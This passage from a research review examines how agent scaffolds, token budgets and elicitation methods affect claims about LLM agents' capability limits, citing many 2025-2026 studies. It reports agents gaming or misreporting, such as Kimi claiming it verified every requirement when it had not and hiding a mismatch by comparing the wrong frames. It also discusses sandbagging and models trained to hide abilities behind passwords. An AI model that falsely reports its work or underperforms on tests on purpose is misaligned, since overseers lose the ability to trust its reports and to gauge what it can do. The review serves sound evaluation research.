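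A failure can also be informative when performance has not plateaued, if the budget was already larger than any user would pay. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing an agent's cost with the cost of human labour. It predicts that an agent's cost will at first grow in proportion to the length of the task, as a person's does, and then much faster once the task is too long for the model. An agent that fails at a day's work after using tokens worth a day's wages is no use as a replacement for the worker, even if it might succeed with ten times the budget.

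Most trials stop far short of that. AISI's security runs, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. At $60 per 50 million tokens, the team's 2-million-token runs would cost two or three dollars each. Larger budgets also become more affordable as token prices fall, and a government may pay for something that a small business would not.

### When does a larger budget buy nothing more?

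The claim that a given budget achieves as much as a larger one would is sound under four conditions:

1. The testers ran well past the budget in question, with enough runs to detect a gain large enough to matter.
2. The failed runs ended because the agent gave up or repeated itself, and not because of a turn cap, a timeout or a full context.
3. The same set-up succeeded on some of the tasks, or on others of similar length, so that the flat curve is not simply one that has yet to leave zero.
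4. The claim names the model, the scaffold, the feedback and whether the tokens went into one run or several.

METR's rerun of Claude Code with four times the tokens is a good example of the first condition. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar check on its own negative result. Agents had to classify or extract information from millions of records, with far too few tokens to consult a large model about each one, so they had to build a method that used fewer tokens. In 48 of 60 runs, the agent's method scored clearly below the same model answering the items one at a time. The cap of 5 million tokens might have caused this, because the scoring filled any missing answers with uninformative ones, and an agent that ran out of tokens before saving its work scored as if it had no skill. The paper also tests a relaxed budget, which can help separate a shortage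 of tokens from a lack of skill.

Such checks can use a lot of compute. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some evaluations of the newest models now need hundreds of millions of tokens. Testers can reduce this by running fewer repeats where the answer is already clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method that does this and cut 57 to 97 percent of the planned trials in nine test settings without changing the overall conclusions. The method samples more cautiously when the measured success rate is close to zero, because a few rare successes matter most there.

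The team could instead have divided the tokens for its 60 runs, up to 120 million in total, among six runs of 20 million. If all six had failed, the upper bound on the success rate at 20 million tokens would have been 39 percent. The 60 short runs give the same bound, but only on the assumption that a long run is equivalent to ten short ones. However, the six long runs would have given a much weaker bound at 2 million tokens, 39 percent instead of 4.9 percent.

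## Does failure carry over to other scaffolds and other models?

The bound on the team's recursive loop applies to one model in one scaffold. The team may want to claim more, for example that adding a planner would not have helped, or that a different model would fail in the same loop. Several studies in 2026 measured how well such results carry over. Some tested scaffold components in many combinations, and others ran the same scaffolds with many models.

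### All combinations of five components

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component was a block of roughly 250 to 450 characters in the model's prompt. The reflection block, for instance, contained instructions to check after each result whether it had yielded anything useful and whether to search differently. The tools block let the model search, look up a keyword and submit an answer.

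The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on HotpotQA. Each HotpotQA question requires facts from more than one article. The F1 score measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, from 0 to 1. The study ran over 32,000 evaluations, including those on other models and a second benchmark. The table shows five of the combinations. A pass is one attempt at 100 questions.

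| Components | 8B, first pass | 8B, average of ten passes | 70B, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.233 | 0.369 |
| Tools, structured reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.391 |
| Tools, reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 | 0.441 |
| Tools, structured reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 | 0.441 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 | 0.372 |

The 8B model scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components, a statistically significant difference. But the best combination depended on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same model solved 22 percent with tools alone, 24 percent with all five components, and 43 percent with tools, structured reasoning and reflection.

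The effect of adding a component also depended on the model. Adding reflection to tools lowered the 8B model's average score by 0.040 but raised the 70B model's by 0.072. This reversal could be chance, because the 70B figures come from a single pass, and a gap of nearly the same size between that model's best combination and the full set was not significant. On Claude Haiku 4.5, scores ranged only from 0.395 to 0.398, whether the scaffold had one component or all five. Liu ran only 8 of the 32 combinations on that model, once each.

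One result did carry over from the 8B model to the 70B model. On both, every combination with tools scored higher than every combination without them. Liu acknowledges that part of this advantage arose because the instruction for submitting an answer was in the tools block, so a model without tools had no set way to submit one.

### How much does "all combinations" cover?

Liu's experiment was exhaustive only for five particular prompts. Each run had at most four steps of 256 tokens, which gave planning and memory little chance to help. The memory block only told the model to keep track of what it had found, whereas many agents store notes in files. Neither benchmark contains long tasks such as repairing software.

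Results also depended on the wording of the same five prompts and the order of the blocks. Liu wrote three versions of the prompts with the same meaning. Tools alone beat the full set in every version, but the ranking of the six combinations tested changed considerably, with rank correlations between 0.14 and 0.49. In a preliminary test of block order, the best order for planning and tools scored 62 percent higher than the worst.

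Allowing for such choices makes the number of scaffolds grow very quickly. With k components that are either on or off, there are 2ᵏ combinations. If the order also matters and each component has w possible wordings, the number is the sum, over every n from 0 to k, of

k! ÷ (k − n)! × wⁿ.

| What varies | Number of scaffolds |
|---|---|
| 5 components, on or off | 32 |
| The same 5, in any order | 326 |
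| The same 5, in any order, with 3 wordings each | 40,696 |
| 10 components, on or off | 1,024 |
| 20 components, on or off | 1,048,576 |

The team's trial used up to 120 million tokens for one scaffold. Repeating it would take up to 3.8 billion tokens for 32 scaffolds and about 4.9 trillion for 40,696. Most of the additional scaffolds would be near-copies, but Liu's results suggest that near-copies can differ a lot.

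### Testing one component at a time

Since testing every combination of components is too expensive, many developers add or remove one component at a time. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) points out that this method misses components that help only when combined. For example, clearing an agent's context may hurt if the agent has no notes, and taking notes may waste tokens if the context never fills up. Together, they could let the agent finish a long task.

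Liu's first pass on the 8B model contains an interaction of this kind. Adding structured reasoning to tools lowered the score by 0.067, and adding reflection lowered it by 0.072. If the two effects simply added up, using both would give

0.284 − 0.067 − 0.072 = 0.145.

The actual score was 0.271. Over ten passes the interaction was smaller. The pair averaged 0.220 against a prediction of 0.175, and it was still no better than tools alone. A tester who had rejected both components after separate tests would never have tried the pair, and would have missed a scaffold that worked about as well as the simplest one.

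Starting from planning and tools, the same tester would miss a combination whose higher score in the first pass was due to chance. In that pass, planning and tools scored 0.204. Adding structured reasoning lowered the score to 0.147 and adding reflection lowered it to 0.160, but adding both raised it to 0.254. Over ten passes, planning and tools averaged 0.222, while the scaffold with all four components averaged only 0.170. The first pass does show how a one-at-a-time search could miss a combination that works.

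Liu also argues that a step-by-step search would fail on GSM8K because it would stop at tools alone. The paper's own scores contradict this. Adding reflection raises accuracy from 22 to 33 percent, and adding structured reasoning as well raises it to 43 percent, the best result in the experiment.

A compromise is to test only some of the combinations. The study of scientific simulators had four components and therefore 16 combinations. Its basic design used eight of them, chosen so that interactions between pairs would not distort the estimated effect of each component. The drawback is that if two components help only together, the results may show that some pair interacts but not which one.

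### Diminishing returns and simple addition

Scaffold scores are submodular, or have diminishing returns, if a component never adds more to a larger scaffold than to a smaller one contained in it. If this were always true, a component that lowered the score of a small scaffold would also lower the score of every larger scaffold built from that scaffold, so it would be safe to discard the component after one bad test.

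Liu tested for diminishing returns by taking each case in which one combination of components contained another and comparing the effect of adding the same new component to both. The component added more to the larger scaffold in 183 of 325 comparisons, or 56 percent. This is weak evidence against diminishing returns, because the 95 percent interval runs from 43 to 66 percent and noise would produce about 50 percent if the components did not interact. None of the 20 largest violations remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Liu puts more weight on a ratio of the gains, which had a median of 0.52, whereas diminishing returns would require at least 1.

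A much simpler model, which starts with a constant and adds a fixed amount for each component present, explains 91.6 percent of the variation in scores among the 32 combinations on the 8B model. Adding terms for all ten pairs of components raises the figure to 93.7 percent but worsens predictions for combinations left out of the fit. Liu concludes that the effects are mostly additive and that developers can assess components independently. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the paper's warning that step-by-step selection is unreliable.

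The additive model's good fit comes mainly from the difference between having tools and not having them. That difference alone accounts for about 86 percent of the variation, based on a calculation from Liu's published scores. The other four components together explain only about two fifths of the rest. The model is therefore a poor guide for choosing the best scaffold among those with tools, which is usually what a developer wants to do.

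### Three scaffolds around five models

Starace compared whole scaffolds in a preregistered study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. The three scaffolds were the single loop, the planner-actor-critic team, and the plan-then-execute design. The study used 53 tasks from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next, and each model had three attempts at each task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the harder level.

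| Model | Single loop | Planner, actor, critic | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Plan-then-execute was the worst scaffold for Claude Haiku and the best for Gemini and GPT-5.5. A team that tested it only on Haiku could easily have dismissed a design that worked very well with other models.

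The largest gap in the table is 28 points, for Claude Opus. The table leaves out runs that ended because Anthropic's service returned an error code that its software development kit did not recognise. If those runs count as failures, the gap for Opus falls to 14 points. The gap also doesn't measure the effect of the scaffold alone, because the single loop had a web browser while the other two had a search tool and a text editor.

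Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. At the easier level, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At the harder level, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. In a statistical test across all five models, scaffold effects differed between models, but not in the predicted direction, so Starace rejected the prediction.

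That rejection depends heavily on the single loop, which had different tools from the other two scaffolds. Those two had identical tools, and at the harder level the gap between them was 26 points for Haiku, about 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. In this cleaner comparison, the stronger Claude models were less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. This doesn't support a general rule, because the same two scaffolds differed by 11 points for Gemini, in the opposite direction.

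Starace reports other flaws in the study. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. The missing runs affected 15 of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level, all with Claude models. Starace also ran every model with reasoning turned off, although the preregistered plan had it on. A model that reasons before it acts may have less need for a separate planner, so the gaps could differ in normal use.

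### The same failure in two scaffolds

Newer models can differ just as sharply. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested 22 pairings of model and scaffold on each of three benchmarks. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 57 percent in OpenHands and 30 percent in PI, a very simple scaffold. GPT-6 Astra did better in PI, solving 60 percent compared with 49 percent in OpenHands. Each pairing attempted each task only once, so GPT's gain of seven tasks could be luck, but Claude's drop of 17 tasks is unlikely to be.

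The logs show the cause of some of these differences. In one task, the model Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image. In both PI and a scaffold called openJiuwen, it started an image editor with a script that didn't quit the program, so the command hung. PI sets no time limit on commands, so the run stayed stuck until the 40-minute deadline. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then identified the problem, found that the program had already saved the image, checked it and passed. Li and colleagues point out that the PI run therefore doesn't show whether Kimi can recover from this mistake.

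OpenHands, by contrast, stops a run when the agent keeps repeating the same failed action. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi had repeatedly tried to edit a file without supplying the required text. Kimi avoided this error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in PI, which may be one reason it did so well there.

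Other failures had more to do with the model's judgement. Kimi failed 45 of the command-line tasks in openJiuwen, and 35 of those runs ended with a report that it had verified every requirement. openJiuwen routinely prompts the agent to check its work again, but these prompts did not decide the result in any of the paired runs Li and colleagues read. Such failures seem more likely to recur elsewhere, but they do not always do so. One task required Kimi to design a game console whose video output matched a reference. Working in openJiuwen, Kimi made the mismatch disappear by comparing the wrong frames, but in DeepSeek's scaffold it fixed the defect and passed every test.

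### When the scaffold hardly matters

The three coding scaffolds that Liu (a different Liu) and Han compared gave much more similar results. On the hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered no more outcomes than repeating a run did, but changing the model altered twice as many. Liu and Han also looked for tasks on which one scaffold reliably beat another. In 12 cases across two models, exactly one of two scaffolds solved the task in each of the two rounds of runs. The same scaffold succeeded both times in 5 cases and a different one did in the other 7, which is about what chance would produce.

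This matters for studies that count how many more tasks several scaffolds solve together than one solves alone. In *ReCreate* (2026), five scaffolds around one model solved 184 software issues between them, while the best scaffold alone solved 147. The paper attributes the 37 additional issues to the choice of scaffold. But five runs of the best scaffold would also have solved more issues than one run, so without that comparison we can't tell how many of the 37 needed a different scaffold.

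Averages can also hide large effects in particular pairings of models and scaffolds. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, for estimated average effects across several benchmarks, the range among eight models was 5.2 times the range among four scaffolds. Yet in *PolyWorkBench* (2026), the success rate of Claude Opus 4.8 varied by 22.5 points across four scaffolds, while that of GLM-5.1 varied by less than one point. Liu and Han also found that OpenCode, which had trailed the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B, led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On the larger set of mostly easier tasks, the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart with that model.

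### Do stronger models need less help?

The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds, partly because the answer varies with the task. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that elaborate scaffolds helped stronger models less when the task was to repair a known software issue. On more open-ended tasks, such as generating a whole repository, stronger models made better use of the added structure.

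Components also differ in how their effects vary from model to model. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) switched planning on and off while keeping the rest of the scaffold fixed. Planning raised the success rate of weaker models, but for stronger ones it mainly lowered costs by cutting redundant checks. Ready-made file tools helped models that were poor at writing shell commands, while models that were good at it did well with the shell alone.

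The answer can also depend on how the scaffold's effect is measured. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compared five scaffolds on small models using four measures, and the effect could appear to rise or fall with model size depending on the measure. For the gap between the best and worst scaffolds, the estimated change per tenfold increase in size was +0.198, with an interval from −0.078 to +0.476, so even its direction is uncertain. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) also found no steady trend in 432 runs. A leading chat model did best with a light scaffold, while a leading reasoning model did best with a strict one.

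Scaffolds tuned to one model sometimes work for others. The scaffold in *MemoHarness* (2026), tuned with GPT-5.3-Codex, improved all six other models tested, by 4 to 23 points. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), however, a scaffold built for one 30-billion-parameter model raised another model's success rate by 24.5 points and lowered a third model's by 12.2. A plausible explanation, from *VERSE* (2026), is that fixes for errors many models make, such as misplaced quotation marks in shell commands, carry over, while fixes for one model's peculiar habits do not.

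### Which failures carry over?

A failure is most likely to carry over to other scaffolds if it already recurs in several well-built ones with different designs. Li and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on 63 command-line tasks in four scaffolds, and it solved between 3 and 10 percent of the tasks in each. Another general-purpose scaffold of similar quality probably wouldn't raise this to 50 percent, although one designed for these tasks might. The evidence that the failure carries over would be stronger if the logs showed the same wrong reasoning in each scaffold after the agent had received clear feedback.

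Average results also carry over fairly well between mature coding scaffolds around the same model, as long as no scaffold cuts replies short or stops runs early. Large effects with an obvious cause, such as the lack of any tool for finding information, carry over fairly well too. A ranking of similar scaffolds is much less reliable, since rewording the prompts can change it.

Failures caused by a hung command, a truncated reply or a full context should not count against scaffolds that handle these problems better. A component's failure on its own is also weak evidence that combinations including it will fail.

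Failures carry over least reliably from one model to another. A weaker model's failure doesn't show that a stronger one would fail, and it's also risky to infer from a stronger model's failure that a weaker one would fail. Claude Opus 5 led GLM-5.3 by 16 points on the command-line tasks in OpenHands, but the two were level in PI. Someone who had tested only Claude in PI and assumed the same lead would have underestimated GLM. To show that its recursive loop also fails with another model, the team would need to run that model in the loop.

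## Can testers bound what untried scaffolds would achieve?

The team might want to claim that no scaffold a skilled group could build around this model would complete the 12 tasks. Evaluators disagree about whether any amount of testing could support a claim about a whole class of scaffolds.

### The case against any upper bound

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that testing cannot establish upper bounds on capability. Their main reason is that nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has brought out the model's best performance. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) says it is widely accepted in AI evaluation that tests establish only lower bounds on capability.

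Barnett and Thiergart's main example comes from computer security. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. Project Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, where it exploited 71 percent in one attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions reports that outside groups used scaffolds to reveal more hacking ability than pre-release tests had measured.

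Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) report an even sharper reversal in *Elicitation or Expansion?*. The small model Qwen3-8B searched a collection of articles to answer a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. It failed in all 128 runs with one scaffold, which puts its success rate there below 2.3 percent, but succeeded in 122 of 128 with another. The first scaffold reused the original question as its second search, so the article it needed never came up, while the other scaffold searched for a name it had just found.

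The sceptical argument doesn't depend on such examples, since a tester's designs may all share a weakness that a later design avoids. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model may pick up missing skills from material in its context, so it could narrowly fail every part of a task when tested and still succeed at the whole task.

Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception in principle. When the worry is that people will misuse a model, testers only have to consider what people could get out of it. If the testers are better at this than every likely attacker, their failure is evidence that attackers would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall well short of that standard.

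### Replacing the users with a stronger team

*When does capability elicitation bound risk*, from Redwood Research, develops this exception into a method. Testers cannot study the future users directly, so they replace them with a "bounding adversary", a team at least as dangerous as the people it stands in for. Applied to scaffolds, the argument has four steps:

1. Describe the people who might use the model, including their numbers, skills, money and access.
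2. Assemble a test team that is at least as strong on every count.
3. Have the team build the best scaffolds it can for tasks that resemble the real ones, or that make up the easier parts of them.
4. If even the team's best scaffold falls short, infer that the users' best would too.

The testers don't have to find the best possible scaffold. They only need this to be true:

best result the users can reach ≤ best result the test team can reach.

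In Redwood's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all the likely attackers combined and are probably more skilled. The attackers could copy better scaffolds from the open-source community, but the contractors can read the same publications.

A bound for one group of users may not hold for another. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* distinguishes malicious users by their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and computing resources. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers can hardly compare themselves with a government's experts, because those experts' abilities are secret.

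Large numbers of users are also a problem for testers, because only the best scaffold matters. Thousands of moderately skilled people trying different ideas may find something that a small expert team misses. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) suggest paying outsiders to join the search. They ran open AI tracks at two hacking competitions, one with 400 teams and one with 8,000. AI teams reached the top 5 percent in the first and the top 10 percent in the second, for $7,500 in bounties. Bounties are therefore a cheap way to add ideas that a developer's own staff may lack.

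The argument is weakest when methods improve after the test. Users may have access to a scaffold published a year later that the testers could not have tried. Redwood suggests forecasting such improvements and repeating the test as methods advance, so that each result has to hold only until the next one. This works if the developer keeps the model on secure servers and can restrict it when a new test turns out badly. If the model's weights are public or stolen, the developer may learn that the bound has failed but can no longer do much about it.

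A stronger test team also doesn't solve sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests. Redwood treats this as a separate problem because testers must then bound what the model would do by itself, as well as what people could do with it.

### Forecasts with a margin

Some evaluators take a middle position. They accept that no test can guarantee limits on a model that will hold regardless of what people invent later, but they would forecast the range of results a well-funded group might reach within a few years and require the top of that range to stay below an agreed threshold. In practice, this means measuring a score and adding a margin for later improvements.

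METR (2024) published an early procedure of this kind. Testers first improve their agent on practice tasks, then ask whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" do better on the real test. METR's guidelines for this stage separate "spurious" failures, which are easy to fix, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. The failed searches about *Blow Out* were spurious, because anyone reading the records could see that the right article had never appeared.

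METR's procedure then sorts tasks into seven levels, with tasks at each level taking a person about four times as long as those at the level below. Adding up the agent's average success rate at each level gives a score L, which converts into a time horizon of

H = 4^L ÷ 60 hours.

For example, an agent with L = 3.34 has a horizon of about 1.7 hours. If testers think further work on the agent could raise L by 0.5, the adjusted horizon is twice as long, about 3.4 hours, and they compare it with the safety threshold.

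To estimate how large the margin should be, METR ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks. In a basic scaffold, the model solved 5 percent before OpenAI's post-training (the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions) and 30 percent after it. METR then added tools to the scaffold, along with a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step, and the score rose to 38 percent. By METR's calculation, post-training had added 26 points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. The scaffold changes had added only 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

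METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well as an agent. But a margin of 8 points would be risky. Each score had an error range of 6 points either way, so if the errors were independent, the true gain could have been from zero to about 16 points. METR also left out several obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the model on human demonstrations. On the other hand, it chose tasks on which its agents were likely to differ, which may have exaggerated the gain.

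Later estimates are no easier to reduce to one figure. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Companies rarely explain their own safety margins in detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's plan to test more often, or change its alert threshold, if progress makes its "safety buffer" too small. The review scored that company's account of later enhancements at 25 percent, partly because the company did not explain which enhancements it had considered.

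### Automated search over scaffolds

In 2026 several groups had AI agents redesign scaffolds to measure how much the scaffolds could still improve. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which an agent reads the records of failed runs, proposes changes to the scaffold's code, tests the new version, and keeps it if it does better. The model inside the scaffold stays the same.

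The gains vary widely. The table shows scores from *AutoSaddler* (2026), *TTHE* (2026), and *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Tasks | Fixed scaffold | After search |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoSaddler* | General-assistant tasks (GAIA2) | 53.0 | 62.0 |
| *AutoSaddler* | Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| *TTHE* | Database questions (BIRD), MiMo V2.5 | 32.0 | 52.0 |
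| Wang and colleagues | Unseen command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1), average of three models | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 77.5 |

Some of this variation comes from the search itself. When *AutoSaddler* repeated its search on GAIA2, the new scaffold scored 58.6 instead of 62.0.

The tasks matter more. In their search on Terminal-Bench, Wang and colleagues used 45 tasks to improve the scaffold, 10 to choose the best version and 34 new ones to test it. The search gained nothing, and they suggest this is because a command line and a basic prompt are already enough for most of the tasks these models can solve. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the agent could revise its scaffold separately for each game, and it wrote its own tools, including one to compare successive frames. On one game, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 100, compared with 11.8 in runs that had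 the same number of game actions but kept the scaffold fixed.

A margin estimated from the command-line tasks would have been zero, 34 points too low for the games. Testers therefore need to estimate the margin on tasks very similar to the ones their claim covers, and even then the average can hide a jump like Naptime's.

### When a search stops improving

Suppose the team runs such a search, and after 40 new scaffolds the model still hasn't completed any of the 12 tasks. If only complete solutions count, every scaffold scores zero, so the team can't use the scores to tell which designs are better.

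Searches also tend to improve accuracy on tasks that the model can already do some of the time. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B 64 attempts at each of 100 legal problems. It solved 53 at least once in the original scaffold, and 49 of those plus 7 others in the optimized one. Average accuracy rose by 25 points, 21 of which came from the 49 problems solved in both. A search can thus raise average accuracy a great deal while hardly changing which tasks the model can solve at all.

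Kim and colleagues' best evidence of a limit comes from 40 scaffolds that one search produced for Qwen3-8B. On hard questions, Qwen3-8B did worse in all 40 than the larger Qwen3-32B did in the original scaffold, whether the models had one attempt or 128. A second search focused on hard questions raised single-attempt accuracy from 56.9 to 59.3 percent, but the share of questions solved at least once in 128 attempts stayed at 73.2 percent, below the larger model's 78.0 percent.

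The larger model serves as a positive control, because its success shows that at least some of the remaining questions could be answered from the available articles. But the percentages are consistent with a set of only 41 hard questions, and if so, the gap at 128 attempts is two questions. The scaffolds also shared a search engine that the optimizer could not change, and the selected ones could make only four model calls and two searches per attempt.

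A search may also stall because of the agent that runs it. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) found that the main bottleneck was how well this agent diagnosed failures, and that several independent searches used a budget better than one long search. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), clearing the search agent's context made it more likely to escape a stall. Results also depend on which parts of the scaffold can be changed. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.3 in the ARC-AGI-3 games when Wang and colleagues let it revise only its memory, and 77.5 when it could also revise its tools and other parts of the scaffold.

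Even the graph of a search can mislead. *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026) warns that the flat stretches in its graph only repeat the last accepted result. One scaffold in that study rose from 0.375 to 0.725 on four validation tasks, but the gain disappeared in a rerun on a larger set. *TransHarness* (2026) reports that an earlier search method gained 2.0 points on the tasks used in the search but lost 4.1 on another benchmark. Lucky scores like these make the best scaffold look better than it is, which is fairly harmless when testers want an upper bound. It is worse if the search builds on a lucky design and abandons a better one.

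A large number of failed scaffolds is not in itself strong evidence of a model's limits. In *HELIX*, Fan and Huang (2026) made 64 variants of a coding scaffold called Pi by swapping in parts from three others, and ran each once on 100 programming tasks. With the same model, Pi solved 50 tasks, only two variants did better, with 51 and 52, and 23 solved none. Some of those zeros may come from the scoring, which required a record of the agent running the test file. Testers should check that a scaffold can solve at least some tasks before counting its failures against the model.

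Reading the failed runs can help show whether the scaffold or the model is at fault. Shah and Kathrotia blame the scaffold if the model found the right fix but, for example, a tool rejected it. They blame the model if the tools worked, the necessary information stayed in context, and every attempt still failed on the substance of the task. This rule is sensible, but it would have wrongly blamed the model for failures on Towers of Hanoi. The models in Apple's trial made wrong moves that no tool had caused, yet MAKER later solved a much larger puzzle by asking for one move at a time.

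A stalled search therefore supports a claim about the kinds of scaffold it could have produced. The claim becomes stronger if fresh searches, run by different agents with wider permission to change the scaffold, all stall at about the same level.

### Testing the testers

A positive control can show whether a test team would have found an ability if the model had it. Researchers train a model to hide something it can do, then see whether other people can get the model to do it.

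Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues did this in *The Elicitation Game*. They trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and then tried to recover the hidden ability without it. In a second set of models, they used a training method called circuit-breaking to make the ability harder to recover. They tested three main approaches:

- **Prompting** included showing the model worked examples and writing the first words of its answer for it. This recovered the ability to answer multiple-choice questions about dangerous weapons in both sets of models, and combining techniques helped.
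- **Activation steering**, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs, was not effective.
- **Fine-tuning** worked best. It was the only approach that recovered the programming ability of the circuit-broken models.

A scaffold acts on a model mostly through prompts and tools, so a team that only builds scaffolds could miss an ability that fine-tuning would reveal. These models are also an extreme case of the sceptics' problem, because thousands of scaffolds might fail with a locked model while one that happened to include the password would succeed.

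Redwood points out two limits of such experiments. Researchers build these models to underperform, and a model that learned to do so on its own might hide its abilities differently. Testers can also check only for abilities they already know how to demonstrate. Trying several ways of hiding an ability would help with the first problem but not the second.

Finding a good scaffold also differs from unlocking a hidden ability, since it may require combining skills that the model already shows separately. A closer control would use a task that an unusual scaffold is already known to solve, and give the test team the model and the task but not the scaffold. GPT-4o on the eighth kitchen recipe would be a suitable case, because ReCAP succeeded there and five other scaffolds failed. If a team rarely rediscovered such scaffolds, its failures on new tasks would be weak evidence for a claim about a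 whole class of scaffolds.

### What would settle the disagreement?

Barnett and Thiergart agree with Redwood that a sufficiently strong test team could bound what a given group of people can do with an existing model. They differ mainly in how confident they are that developers can assemble such a team and keep its results up to date. Those who favour forecasts must also assume that past elicitation gains are a guide to future ones. Sceptics can reply that a single new idea raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5 to 71 percent.

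A record of past forecasts would test that assumption. Before releasing a model, testers could publish the highest score they expect anyone to reach with it on certain tasks within a year and at a stated cost. A year later, they would compare this limit with the best result from any outside team. If 59 such limits held in a row, the formula for zero successes would put the method's failure rate below 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

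That calculation treats the forecasts as independent, but forecasts from the same year would not be. One new technique, such as a better way to preserve a model's reasoning between calls, could push many models past their predicted limits at once. The record would need to cover several years in which methods changed a lot. Even then, it could miss a model that hides an ability, because the outside teams might also fail to find that ability.

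## What has been proved impossible for LLM agents?

Unlike trials, which can never cover every scaffold, a proof can cover every member of a class it defines. An impossibility theorem has to specify the class of systems, the resources they may use, the task, and what counts as failure. Changing any one of these can make an impossible task easy.

Parity is the task of saying whether a string of N zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) proves that a team of transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, needs a total number of steps that grows at least in proportion to N to solve parity without tools. This holds however many agents share the work. A step is roughly one token written or one message passed, and solving parity means answering correctly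 for every string of length N.

This theorem does not apply to an agent with a Python tool. If the string is already in a file, the model can write a short program to count the ones, using no more tokens for a million digits than for ten. A more lenient definition of failure also removes the limit, since an agent that always answers "odd" is correct for half of all strings without reading any of them.

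### The argument of "Hallucination Stations"

In July 2025 a father and son made a much broader claim. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that neither a language model nor an agent built on one can correctly carry out tasks above a certain complexity. Their argument has four steps:

1. A transformer's attention mechanism compares the tokens in its context with one another. For a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, this takes about N² × d operations, however hard the question is. On any 17-token prompt, the small model Llama-3.2-3B performed exactly 109,243,372,873 operations.
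2. Some tasks need more operations than that. For example, there are n^k strings of length k over a set of n tokens, so listing them all takes at least n^k steps, which soon exceeds N² × d.
3. Such tasks always exist. The time-hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965, guarantees that computers given sufficiently more time can solve problems that they cannot solve in less.
4. Therefore, if a prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is smaller than N, the model or agent "will unavoidably hallucinate".

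Sikka and Sikka count a response as a hallucination even if it is correct by accident. They also conclude that agents cannot in general check each other's work, because checking can take as long as doing the task. They say an agent would have to compare a proposed route through 20 cities with about 10^17 others to confirm that it is the shortest.

The claim reached a wide audience through an interview in Wired and articles such as Landymore's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*.

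### One pass and a whole run

The N² × d operations are the cost of one pass through the model, which produces one token. The model makes another pass for the next token, and each pass adds to the total. If it writes T tokens after a prompt of N, the attention mechanism performs on the order of

(N + T)² × d

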